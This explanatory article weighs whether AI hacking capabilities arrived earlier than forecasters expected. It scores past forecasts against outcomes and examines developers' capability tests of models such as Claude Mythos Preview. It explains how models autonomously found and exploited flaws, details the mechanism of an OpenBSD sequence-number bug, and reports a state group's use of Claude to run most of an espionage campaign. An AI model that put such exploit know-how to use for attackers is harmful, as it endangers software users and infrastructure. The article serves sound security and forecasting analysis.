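# Are AI dangers such as autonomous hacking arriving sooner than skeptics expected? The evidence and how to weigh it

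## The claim, the people who dispute it and the terms they use

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can read and write computer code. A model that reads code well can find mistakes that would let an attacker in, and security researchers have worried about attackers using models this way for about as long as the public has had chatbots. In April 2026, a public dispute began over whether this danger had arrived early and whether other AI dangers were therefore closer than skeptics had thought.

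On April 7 Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, announced a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, and said it did not plan to make it generally available. The announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), said that AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities". The company reported thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model that was not intended as a hacking tool, and Anthropic attributed its hacking ability to general skill at coding and reasoning. This suggests that any developer whose models get good enough at programming will end up with models that have similar hacking ability.

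Anthropic gave two reasons for holding the model back. It expected similar abilities to spread soon, possibly to people who would not handle them carefully, and it wanted to give defenders a head start. It also lacked good enough safeguards, meaning the trained refusals, filters and account checks that stop users from getting harmful help from a model, and it planned to test new ones on a less dangerous model first. It instead gave access to the members of Project Glasswing: eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in usage credits to find and fix flaws. Because access was limited, most of the people who later argued about Mythos Preview could not run it.

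Within days, the *New York Times* columnist Thomas Friedman interrupted his writing on the war with Iran to discuss an advance that had "arrived sooner than expected". In *Anthropic's restraint is a terrifying warning sign*, Friedman (2026) interpreted the news this way: "Superintelligent AI is arriving faster than anticipated, at least in this area." He imagined children taking down the power grid after school and called on the United States and China to cooperate, as nuclear powers once had to.

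More models followed quickly. OpenAI, Anthropic's main American rival, released GPT-5.5 on April 23 (*Introducing GPT-5.5*, 2026). On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5, a Mythos-class model, to the public (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). Fable 5 had filters against dangerous use, and the related Mythos 5 went at first only to selected Glasswing partners, according to *Behold Mythos!* from the education company DeepLearning.AI. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3. Its *Safety overview* (2026) rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first time the company had given a model that rating. The rating means that the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and devise new ways to exploit them, without anyone guiding each step, if it has suitable tools and access. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, according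 to Rojas (2026) in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*.

### Three claims that travel together

Friedman's column combines three claims that should be separated. The first is that AI models became good at hacking earlier than expected. The second is that the resulting break-ins, thefts and outages are also coming early. The third is that if hacking came early, other serious dangers from AI will too, such as help with biological weapons or systems that escape human control.

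Each of these claims needs different evidence. Tests and newly found flaws can show that AI has the ability to hack, but only data on victims, losses and the number of attacks can establish the damage. The claim about other dangers also depends on progress in hacking being a fair guide to progress elsewhere, which hacking results alone can't show.

Many people accept one of these claims and reject the next. Isaac Evans, who runs the software security firm Semgrep, called Anthropic's Mythos model "a real technical advance" in Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026). But he said that what is known about how such abilities carry over to practice did not support the alarm. Jiwon Lim accepted Anthropic's account of what Mythos could do in *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies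 (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Lim still called fears of AI-driven cyberattacks "understandable, but misplaced", because attackers were mostly using AI to speed up old methods.

People who doubt the ability do not always doubt the damage. Bruce Schneier, one of the best-known writers on computer security, doubted that Claude Mythos was a step change in an interview, *Claude Mythos Is Mostly "Marketing Hype"*. Yet Schneier and Raghavan (2026), in *What Anthropic's Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity*, thought there might be "a few years of constant hacks" before defenders came out ahead. Schneier can hold both views because he thinks smaller models are just as capable, so they could cause the same trouble without Mythos.

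Some people extend the claim to other dangers. In *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, asks policymakers to look beyond misuse when they consider the model. "Loss of control" here means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, as distinct from a criminal using one.

### The parties

The proponents say the ability is real, new enough to matter and urgent. Anthropic is the obvious one, and it has a commercial interest in being believed. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, made the case to a general audience in an April video that described Mythos as "an AI that can break into almost any computer on Earth". He later retracted that line. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, he put himself at 50/50 on the title question and explained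 where he had reasoned too hastily. He had started from the fact that Mythos could apparently find major flaws in every important browser and operating system, much as the best state hacking groups can, and that those groups can get into almost any ordinary device with effort. But iPhones are unusually hard to break into, and a model that finds serious flaws may still fail to string enough of them together to get in. He still held that society should respond to the absolute level of ability and the trend, and that the size of the jump from one model to the next matters much less.

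Skeptics of the capability claims doubt that the models are as capable, or their abilities as new, as their makers say. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI industry, published *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown* within days of the announcement. He argued that the test he examined had a standard protection switched off, that freely downloadable models could already do a fair amount of the same work in simplified form, and that Mythos was only incrementally better than its recent predecessors. He still thought the demonstration showed a need for regulation. In *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?*, Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology and attention, pointed out that researchers had reported language models exploiting known flaws in 2024, and that Anthropic had made almost the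 same claims about an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. Newport would discount AI companies' claims almost entirely until outsiders had checked them.

If older and cheaper models could already do much of what Mythos did, then Mythos was a smaller jump than Anthropic suggested, but those abilities arrived before April 2026. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, another think tank, takes this view in *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, arguing that models already showed sophisticated hacking skills throughout 2025 and that governments should therefore treat the trend as an urgent security risk. Marcus and Newport have a good case against Anthropic's publicity, but a much weaker one against the idea that the danger came early.

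Skeptics of rapid harm accept that AI has the ability but expect defenses, cost and slow adoption to limit or delay the damage. The best known are the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who set out their position in April 2025 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They use "normal" broadly enough to include electricity and the internet. In November 2026, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan again called AI transformative but argued that slow change in people and organizations sets the pace of its effects. They also called resilience, society's capacity to absorb shocks, the most neglected defense.

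Security practitioners hold differing views. The developer Simon Willison thought the restricted release of Claude Mythos was justified (*Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, 2026). A practitioner named Lindner told Fortune (2026) that his side of the business finds flaws every day and has "a pile of them that we just don't fix", so a machine that finds more would change little.

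### From a flaw to a break-in

Lindner's remark makes sense only if finding a flaw, exploiting it and breaking into an organization are separate things. Suppose a hospital runs a program that receives referral letters over the internet. The programmer set aside a fixed amount of memory for each patient's name and forgot to check that the name fits. A name that is too long overwrites memory that the program needs for something else.

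*Vulnerability discovery* means finding a weakness in software that an attacker could use. Someone who reads the code and notices the missing check has done this, but nothing has happened to the hospital yet. The flaw is a *zero-day* as long as the people who could fix the program don't know about it, and no patch exists.

Most overlong names would only crash the program. To take control of it, an attacker needs *exploit development*, which means turning a known weakness into a working way to make a system do what its owner forbids. This can be harder than finding the weakness, because modern software has layers of protection against such flaws. One layer is the sandbox, which isolates a program from the rest of the machine, and an attacker may have to combine several flaws to get past it. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI stresses the distinction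 between the two skills, and it finds a clear advance in exploit development but a much less certain one in discovery.

To turn a working exploit into an intrusion, an attacker still has to find a hospital that runs the faulty program, get in, move from that machine to the one with the patient records, and copy or lock them before anybody notices. The flaw stops being a zero-day once the program's makers issue a patch, but a hospital that has not installed the patch is as exposed as before. Instead of exploiting a flaw, some attackers telephone the front desk, pretend to be from the IT department and ask for a password, a kind of trickery called social engineering. Lindner also complained that Mythos does little about social engineering.

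An attack is *autonomous* when a model is given a goal and carries out the attack without further human guidance. If a criminal asks a chatbot to write one piece of an exploit, tests it, and then asks for the next piece, the attack is AI-assisted but not autonomous.

Researchers test models' hacking skills on simulated targets. A *capture-the-flag task* is a self-contained hacking puzzle that the model solves by retrieving a hidden string of characters. A *cyber range* is a simulated computer network on which a model can attempt a complete attack. Some researchers also convert results into a *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. A model with a two-hour horizon at 50 percent succeeds about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours. The *doubling time* is how many months it takes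 for that horizon to double.

In 2026, observers disagreed about whether GPT-5.5 was as good at hacking as Mythos Preview. Epoch AI found that part of the disagreement came from *saturated benchmarks*, tests on which the best models all score too close to the maximum to be told apart. Another part came from differing *checkpoints*, saved versions of a model that share its name but vary in ability. Some people had results for an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview that was weaker than the version Glasswing members received.

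*Open-weight models* are models whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Users can remove trained refusals and run the models without a company checking their accounts. Withdrawing an ability is therefore much harder once open-weight models have it.

### When a result favors neither side

Each side in this dispute tends to greet a new result as confirmation. The *likelihood ratio* is a simple check on that habit. It is how probable an observation is if one view is true, divided by how probable it is if the rival view is true:

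likelihood ratio = P(observation | view A) ÷ P(observation | view B)

Multiply the odds a person gave view A beforehand by this ratio, and the product is the odds they should give it afterward.

An example with invented numbers compares two views. On the "early" view, AI hacking is years ahead of schedule, and on the "on time" view, it is improving about as fast as informed people expected. People with either view expect models to improve, so both would have given a 95 percent chance that a new model would beat the previous one on a hacking test. When one does, the ratio of the two probabilities is 0.95 ÷ 0.95, or 1, and a reader who started at even odds stays at even odds. If a model instead took over a well-defended network unaided, in a year when people with the early view gave that a 60 percent chance and people with the on-time view gave it 10 percent, the ratio would be 6. Even odds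 would then become 6 to 1 in favor of the early view, or about 86 percent.

Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview is weaker evidence of danger than it looked in April, because a company that wanted attention might also hold back a model. Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, pointed to OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 in 2019 and described a routine of "scare, hype, release". Wiblin found better evidence in the announcement, where Anthropic published cryptographic hashes of flaws it was not yet revealing. A hash is a digital fingerprint that reveals nothing about a document but lets its owner prove later that the document existed. A bluffing company would be less likely to set itself a test it could publicly fail, so the hashes favor the claim that the model was dangerous, though nobody can say by how much.

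Marcus's favorite observation in June was that two months had passed and "the world has not ended". Wiblin had already answered a version of this by saying that safeguards might be working, most break-ins might still be hidden, and criminals might be slow to change their habits. If someone who believed in the danger would still have given an 80 percent chance of two quiet months, and someone who thought it was hype would have given 98 percent, the ratio is about 1.2 in Marcus's favor. That would raise the probability that the danger is hype from 50 percent to only 55 percent.

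The probabilities must be the ones each side would have given in advance, because afterward almost anyone can believe they expected what happened. Marcus deserves some credit for telling his readers in April not to panic. Friedman forecast what would follow if the tool became widely available. It was not widely available during the two months when only chosen partners had Mythos Preview, and the public release of Fable 5, with filters, met his condition only in part.

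## What forecasters and skeptics had predicted, and how it turned out

Many of the people who said in April 2026 that AI hacking had come early had never said when they expected it. Testing the claim requires forecasts written in advance, and a handful exist, mostly from government agencies, academics and forecasting projects. These forecasters tended to underestimate what AI models would be able to do, but it is harder to judge how well they predicted damage.

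### What makes a forecast scorable

A scorable forecast has a date, a probability and a resolution rule, meaning the conditions that settle whether the event happened. One common measure, the Brier score, is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (p − x)²

In this formula, p is the probability the forecaster gave, and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster who gave 30 percent to something that then happened scores (0.3 − 1)², or 0.49, while one who gave it 80 percent scores 0.04. Lower scores are better, and answering 50 percent to every question always scores 0.25. A single question is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, because about three in ten events that are correctly given a 30 percent chance will still happen.

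Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of the intelligence agency GCHQ that defends against hacking, expresses probabilities in words with fixed meanings. On the scale British intelligence analysts share, "unlikely" means roughly 25 to 35 percent, "likely" 55 to 75 percent, "highly likely" 80 to 90 percent and "almost certain" 95 percent or more. So when something the NCSC called unlikely happens, its analysts have not necessarily made a mistake.

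### Forecasts of what AI could do

In June 2021, seventeen months before the release of ChatGPT, Micah Musser and Ashton Garriott published *Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. They wrote mainly about defense, where they expected machine learning to bring incremental improvements and thought it unlikely to transform the field without further breakthroughs. Large language models were arguably such a breakthrough, so the forecast was not clearly wrong. But Musser and Garriott did not estimate the probability of a breakthrough, which was what a reader in 2021 most needed to know.

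The same month, Mirsky, Demontis and colleagues (2021), in *The Threat of Offensive AI to Organizations*, reviewed the research and surveyed experts from academia, industry and government, including people at Microsoft, IBM and Airbus. They listed 33 ways attackers could use AI and rated 24 as significant threats, with exploit development in the top category. They did not expect AI to run attacks alone, writing that AI technologies were "not mature enough to create agents able to carry on attacks" without human supervision (quoted in Happe, 2025, *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing*). They also did not expect botnets (groups of hijacked computers) to be able to find their own way through an organization's network "in the near future".

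How well that judgment held up depends on how long the near future is. Happe's history of the research begins in July 2023 with a prototype that could raise its own privileges on a single Linux machine that researchers had made vulnerable. By February 2025, Happe and his colleagues had a prototype that attacked a realistic company network built on Active Directory, the Microsoft system that most large companies use to manage logins. It worked, but its results varied from one run to the next. Mirsky and colleagues' judgment therefore held for at least two years, but a laboratory prototype contradicted it before four years had passed.

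They also made a less noticed prediction that has held up better. Because AI automates work, they thought attackers might replace a few slow, covert campaigns with many fast ones that overwhelm defenders. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the NCSC described attackers' AI tools similarly, as quick, exhaustive, cheap to run at scale and noisy enough to detect easily.

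The NCSC's own forecasts are easier to check against what happened. In *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, published in January 2024, it judged that more advanced uses of AI in hacking were unlikely before 2025. It expected finding flaws, writing exploits and moving through a network to keep relying on human expertise in the near term. It explicitly assumed no significant breakthrough in transformative AI during that period.

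The 2025 date more or less held for attackers. In November 2024, Google disclosed the first real-world vulnerability that its AI agent had found, an exploitable flaw in the database program SQLite, but Google was looking for flaws to fix. A more specific forecast in the assessment did worse. The analysts expected AI to give the most capable state hackers only "minimal uplift" over the next two years in lateral movement, or going from one machine inside a network to the next. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to do 80 to 90 percent of an espionage campaign. Lateral movement was among the stages that Anthropic said the AI had carried out mostly on its own, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Why ‘AI-Powered’ Cyber-Attacks Are Not a Serious Threat …Yet*. If Anthropic's account is right, the forecast was too low, but some experts distrusted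 the account because Anthropic published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other defenders look for the same intruder.

In its next assessment, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, the NCSC judged that fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were unlikely "to 2027" and that skilled people would have to stay involved. That October, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *International AI Safety Report*, an update for governments with an advisory panel from 30 countries. They still saw "significant weaknesses" in AI systems' ability to carry out a full attack without human guidance, and they called humans and AI working together the main near-term threat. They cited the NCSC for this, so the two judgments are not independent.

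Bengio and colleagues were mostly describing the AI of 2025, and I know of no reason to think they were wrong at the time. But their description went out of date quickly, with Mythos Preview arriving six months later. On December 1, 2026, the NCSC told organizations to reassess their risk after two models solved the UK AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test, a simulated network with no planted flaw, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). The NCSC's own headline was *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

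Whether the "unlikely" event has now happened depends on what the NCSC meant by the "development" of fully automated advanced attacks. If demonstrating the ability is enough, the models have come close, although nobody was defending the simulated network. If a real attacker must have used it against a real victim, the attacks that the NCSC described in November 2026 don't qualify, because they used familiar weaknesses and were hardly advanced. It is also unclear whether "to 2027" includes 2027. Even on the reading least favorable to the NCSC, the forecast would be only a moderate miss, because its analysts had given the event about a three in ten chance.

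The forecasters usually accused of expecting too much too soon also expected this development later than it came. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published in April 2025, follows a fictional company called OpenBrain month by month. In January 2027 OpenBrain decides not to release its model Agent-2. By February the model is only a little worse at hacking than the best humans, and the company can run thousands of copies at once. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, and described its skill in similar words, in April 2026, about ten months ahead of the story. The comparison is weak because it sets fiction against a developer's account of its own product, and because the scenario describes one possible path without giving a probability for each month.

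### A panel that was overtaken within months

The clearest numerical miss was about programming, which Anthropic says is one source of Mythos Preview's hacking skill. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which includes AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record on earlier forecasting questions). In the fourth wave, from November 20 to December 20, 2025, the institute asked how well the best model would do on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. Bengio and colleagues had reported in October that the top reasoning model solved none of the hard problems without outside tools.

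In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted a score of 14 percent for 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent within a few months of the forecast, by the time the institute wrote up the results.

The 33 percent score is weaker evidence than it sounds because it means solving five of only 15 problems, as a reader pointed out in a comment under the post. Four earlier models had each solved one problem, but together they had solved three different ones, which makes the jump to five look smaller. The panel also disagreed widely, with a quarter of the superforecasters expecting at least 60 percent by 2030. Still, the institute had already reported in September 2025 that domain experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress on three other benchmarks, in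 mathematics, general knowledge and reading long texts.

Several of these misses seem to come from one mistaken assumption. In 2021 and again in January 2024, the forecasters assumed that an attacker would have to train an AI system, and so would need good data, money and expertise. The NCSC wrote that quality training data would "remain crucial" up to 2025. Happe lists cheap access to capable, already trained models among the reasons language models turned out to be surprisingly good at this work. By November 2026 the NCSC was blaming freely available hacking frameworks that people combine with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (black-market access to commercial models).

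### Forecasts of damage

The best-specified forecast about harm came from the forecasting arm of RAND, an American research organization. On December 19, 2025 it opened a question, the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025), which asked about critical infrastructure in any G20 country before July 1, 2026. To resolve "Yes", three things had to be true of the same attack:

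- It made substantial use of AI. Phishing messages written by AI were enough, and so was credible reporting that called the attack "AI-assisted".
- A government, a major security firm or a similar body attributed it to a state or a state-linked group.
- It disrupted power, water, transport, hospitals, finance or another listed sector. A two-hour outage or losses above $1 million would do. Espionage alone would not.

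By the time the question closed, 67 people had made 327 forecasts. The final crowd probability was 4 percent, and the event did not happen, which gives a Brier score of 0.0016. This score overstates the crowd's foresight because six months had already passed by then. The 4 percent is weak evidence of what forecasters believed in December.

The result is still informative, because the question required so little AI involvement and damage. In the question's background section, RAND's staff cited a survey in which half of the respondents at critical infrastructure organizations reported an AI-powered attack in the past year. If attacks that common were also serious, we might expect at least one to have qualified. But the rules excluded attacks by criminals, who do much of the world's hacking, and attacks that no one could attribute to a state in time. They also excluded attacks on some countries,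 including Poland. Britain and the EU blamed Russia's security service for a December 2025 attack on Poland's energy grid, but that attack would not have counted in any country because it failed to cut the power.

The NCSC's forecasts of damage are much vaguer. In January 2024 its analysts called it almost certain that AI would increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over two years. They gave no number of attacks and no way to isolate AI's share, so no one can tell whether the forecast was right. Their 2025 judgment about the form of the harm is easier to check. They expected more attacks of familiar kinds and few new ones, and by the NCSC's own account that is what happened. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, described a growing risk "not because AI has invented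 new ways to attack us" when he launched its annual review in November 2026. The danger came from old weaknesses that attackers could now find and exploit on a far larger scale.

Officials have made bolder predictions about timing in 2026. On June 22, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, issued a joint warning titled *The AI shift in cyber risk*. They expected AI to transform both attack and defense, and wrote, "The timeline is not years, it is months." Mishcon de Reya's *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026), the law firm's summary for clients, called such a joint statement rare.

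Three months later, software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but no comparable rise in attacks had appeared, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). On November 3, experts had still not seen exploitation rise in step with the number of flaws found. On November 24, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. These statements can all be true, because attackers who switch to AI tools raise the number of AI-assisted attacks even if the total stays flat. Nobody can yet tell how much of the increase represents additional harm.

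### The record side by side

| Forecast | What the forecasters expected | What had happened by December 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musser and Garriott, June 2021 | Incremental change, barring breakthroughs | Language models, arguably a breakthrough | Condition not met |
| Mirsky and colleagues, June 2021 | No unsupervised attacks across a network "in the near future" | Unreliable prototype by February 2025 | Too vague to score |
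| NCSC, January 2024 | Advanced uses unlikely before 2025 | No clear case among attackers by then | Roughly right |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | Near the best human hackers by February 2027 | Anthropic described similar skill in April 2026 | About ten months slow |
| NCSC, May 2025 | Fully automated advanced attacks unlikely to 2027 | Done in simulation, without defenders | Open; depends on wording |
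| Bengio and colleagues, October 2025 | Human-AI teams the main near-term threat | Models solved the hardest UK test range | Soon out of date on ability |
| Forecasting Research Institute, late 2025 | 14 percent on hard coding problems in 2026 | At least 33 percent | Far too low |
| RAND Forecasting Initiative, December 2025 | 4 percent chance (final figure) of a state-linked, AI-enabled disruption | Did not happen | Right |

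### Were the skeptics wrong?

Most of the people usually named as skeptics are missing from that table because they made few predictions specific enough to score. In April, Gary Marcus advised against panic but gave no time frame. Cal Newport's rule for reading company announcements is sensible but is not a forecast. Jiwon Lim called the fear of AI-driven attacks misplaced without saying how much harm would justify it. A headline like Infosecurity Magazine's, "Not a Serious Threat …Yet", cannot be proved wrong because "yet" sets no deadline.

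"AI as Normal Technology", by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gave a timescale of decades, so 2026 is too soon to judge it. Schneier and Raghavan forecast a "few years of constant hacks", which is fairly alarming and gives a rough duration. I would give them more credit than most, although checking their forecast would still require deciding what counts as constant.

The claim that skeptics were wrong is therefore mostly unproven. The documented underestimates came from expert panels and official bodies that took the danger seriously. Even *AI 2027*, hardly a skeptical forecast, predicted that hacking capabilities would arrive later than they did. This makes "earlier than expected" a stronger claim than it would be if only skeptics had been surprised.

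Proponents also made few dated predictions. Thomas Friedman's power-grid scenario was conditional, and Rob Wiblin's retracted line was a claim about the present. The Five Eyes agencies came closest to a dated warning, and five months later they appear to have been early about the surge in attacks and right about the surge in patches. Martin noted in September that the nature of the "fundamental transformation" they warned of was still unclear, which makes that warning hard to prove wrong.

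The ability forecasts that can be scored were too low or, at best, about right. There is no clear evidence that forecasters overestimated damage, because the one well-specified damage forecast was correct and the alarming statements about damage were too vague to be proved wrong. Damage also takes longer to measure than ability. A benchmark score appears the day a model comes out, but a victim may take months to find an intrusion, and governments may take longer to blame a state for it, so some damage from the first half of 2026 may still come to light.

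For the same reason, the RAND result should change opinions only a little. Suppose that in December 2025 someone who expected early damage gave the event a 20 percent chance, and someone who expected slow damage gave it 3 percent. The event did not happen, so the likelihood ratio was 0.80 ÷ 0.97, or about 0.82. Someone who had thought the two views equally likely would lower their probability of early damage from 50 percent to about 45 percent.

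### Forecasts still open

The NCSC has made several forecasts for the period to 2028, which its latest assessment, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026), also covers. In its annual review, the agency rates it highly likely that attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on British critical infrastructure by 2028 (reported in Constantin, *NCSC annual review*, 2026). Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The NCSC also thinks it highly likely that China, Russia and other states will "routinely" use AI in hacking by then, and it names China as the state best placed to use AI against infrastructure.

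The NCSC also made a forecast, easily confused with the ransomware one, about attackers using AI against known flaws in old infrastructure technology. EconoTimes' *UK Cyber Agency Warns AI Malware Could Target Critical Infrastructure* (2026) traces it to a parliamentary answer of July 8, which also rated it highly likely. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, a June account of a speech by Horne, has only "likely". On the yardstick, "likely" means 55 to 75 percent and "highly likely" means 80 to 90, but a summary of a speech may not follow the yardstick.

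This is less of a reversal from "unlikely to 2027" than it seems, because the forecasts concern different events. A criminal gang could use AI-written malware in an attack that people direct at every step, which would fulfil the 2028 forecast without contradicting the 2025 one. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), a chapter of the same review, is also fairly restrained. It says AI is unlikely to change what hostile actors want, but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient.

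These forecasts will be harder to score than they need to be because their deadlines and terms are vague. "By 2028" could mean by January 1, 2028 or by the end of that year. The headline on Horne's warning, the NCSC's *Cyber chief*, puts AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure "within two years", which points to November 2028. The press accounts also don't make clear whether "AI-powered malware" means code that a model helped to write, which would be much easier to find, or code that queries a model while it runs.

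Horne's nearest deadline is the vaguest. He spoke of the "real prospect" of an unprecedented rise in incidents in the coming months. Any rise can be measured against the 1,831 reports the NCSC received in the year to August 2026, of which 337 needed its support and 80 were nationally significant. If the count for the year to August 2027 is about the same, it will be hard to say that the warning came true. RAND will not provide a new crowd forecast to compare with it, because the RAND Forecasting Initiative has closed and its site is now a read-only archive.

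## Developers' own tests of models the public could not run

The test results that surprised people in April 2026 came from Anthropic's own testing. OpenAI published similar results about GPT-6 Astra in September. Each company chose the tests, ran most of them and decided what to publish. Both had a product to sell, and few readers could try the models on the same tasks.

### What Anthropic reported about Mythos Preview

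*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), published on the day of the announcement, described how Anthropic had searched for flaws. The company put a program and its source code in a container with no internet connection and asked Mythos Preview, in roughly those words, to find a security vulnerability. Many copies of the model worked at once, each on a different file, starting with the files the model had ranked most likely to contain a flaw. Another copy then checked whether each reported flaw was real and serious enough to matter.

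The most quoted result was about exploit development. In March, *Reverse engineering Claude's CVE-2026-2796 exploit* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox over two weeks. Anthropic then tested how often its models could turn Firefox flaws into working exploits. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and gained partial control in another 29 attempts.

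Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report released with the model, gives fuller numbers. According to *Section 3*, an online summary of its hacking chapter, the model was given 50 groups of crashes in the part of Firefox that runs code from web pages, with five attempts at each group. It succeeded in 181 of the 250 attempts, or 72.4 percent. Nearly all the successes used the same two flaws. When Anthropic removed those two, the share of attempts that ended in full control fell to 4.4 percent, or 11 in 250. Mythos Preview exploited four different flaws in all, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, and not reliably.

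The 181 is therefore a count of successful attempts, most of which got in the same way. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) blurs this by calling them "181 usable attacks". "Usable" is also too strong, because the test copy of Firefox lacked the browser's sandbox and other layers of protection, as Carlini and colleagues say in a footnote. An attacker with one of these exploits would control the process that runs a web page's code, but would need at least one more flaw to reach the rest of the computer. Still, an attacker needs only one flaw that works reliably, and the test shows a very large gain in reliability.

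In a broader but less publicized test, Anthropic ran its models once on each of about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand open-source projects. It graded the worst crash in each run from tier 1, an ordinary crash, to tier 5, complete control over what the program does next. Opus 4.6's highest result was a single tier 3 crash. Mythos Preview reached tier 5 on ten fully patched programs. Ten successes in 7,000 is a low rate, but an attacker can repeat the search for the price of computing time.

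### The OpenBSD flaw

The best-known discovery was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security and often used in firewalls. When an OpenBSD machine sends data over the internet, the receiver reports which stretches have arrived, and OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps. If one report both closes the only gap and opens a new one, OpenBSD tries to attach the new gap to a list entry it has just deleted, and the machine crashes.

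This ought to be impossible, because the report would have to start both before the gap and after everything the receiver had already acknowledged. But OpenBSD compared two positions in the data by subtracting one from the other and checking whether the result was negative. Positions are 32-bit numbers that wrap around to zero, so the comparison works only if the two are within 2³¹ of each other. OpenBSD never checked where a report started, so an attacker could make both comparisons come out true by placing the start about 2³¹ away.

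Human reviewers understandably missed this flaw, which lets an attacker crash a machine remotely and repeatedly but not break into it. Carlini and colleagues call it the most critical flaw they found in OpenBSD after about a thousand runs, which cost just under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found it cost less than $50, but they warn that this lower figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody knows beforehand which run will succeed.

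### Anthropic's own caveats

Anthropic published several of Mythos Preview's failures along with its successes. In the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most servers, the model found flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but after several thousand scans it had not turned any into a working remote exploit. It did build nearly a dozen exploits that combined two, three or four flaws to give an ordinary user full control of a machine. It also found a flaw in a program that keeps cloud customers apart on shared hardware, but could not exploit it. According to *Section 3*, outside testers who tried the model before release reported that it found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox.

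People also helped build the most serious browser exploit that Carlini and colleagues describe, a web page that let an attacker write directly to the core of the operating system once a victim opened it. Mythos Preview found the browser flaws and combined them into a partial exploit by itself. Staff then "worked with Mythos Preview to increase its severity", adding an escape from the sandbox and a way to gain full privileges. Anthropic says that the model needed no help after the initial request to find a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system and write an exploit that gives an outsider complete control of a file server. That flaw was unusually easy to exploit because none of the protections that would normally have stopped the attack applied.

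The biggest caveat concerns Anthropic's claim of "thousands" of serious flaws. The company would not describe more than 99 percent of them because the makers of the affected software had not yet patched them. It also projected its severity counts from 198 reports that professional reviewers had checked. The reviewers agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 percent of those reports. Anthropic reasoned that if that rate held for the rest, the model had found more than a thousand additional critical flaws.

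Later data suggest that the projection was too high. Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (2026) compares its Claude models' ratings of 1,868 flaws with those of outside security firms. Overall agreement is again 88 percent, but the firms agreed with only 170 of Claude's 302 critical ratings. They also raised 19 other flaws to critical, for a total of 189. If the April projection had the same error, the true number would be more than a third lower.

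### OpenAI's "Critical" rating for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI took about a month to decide on its rating. On August 7, in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company said that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. On September 1, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it said that the model had. A model qualifies if it meets either of these conditions:

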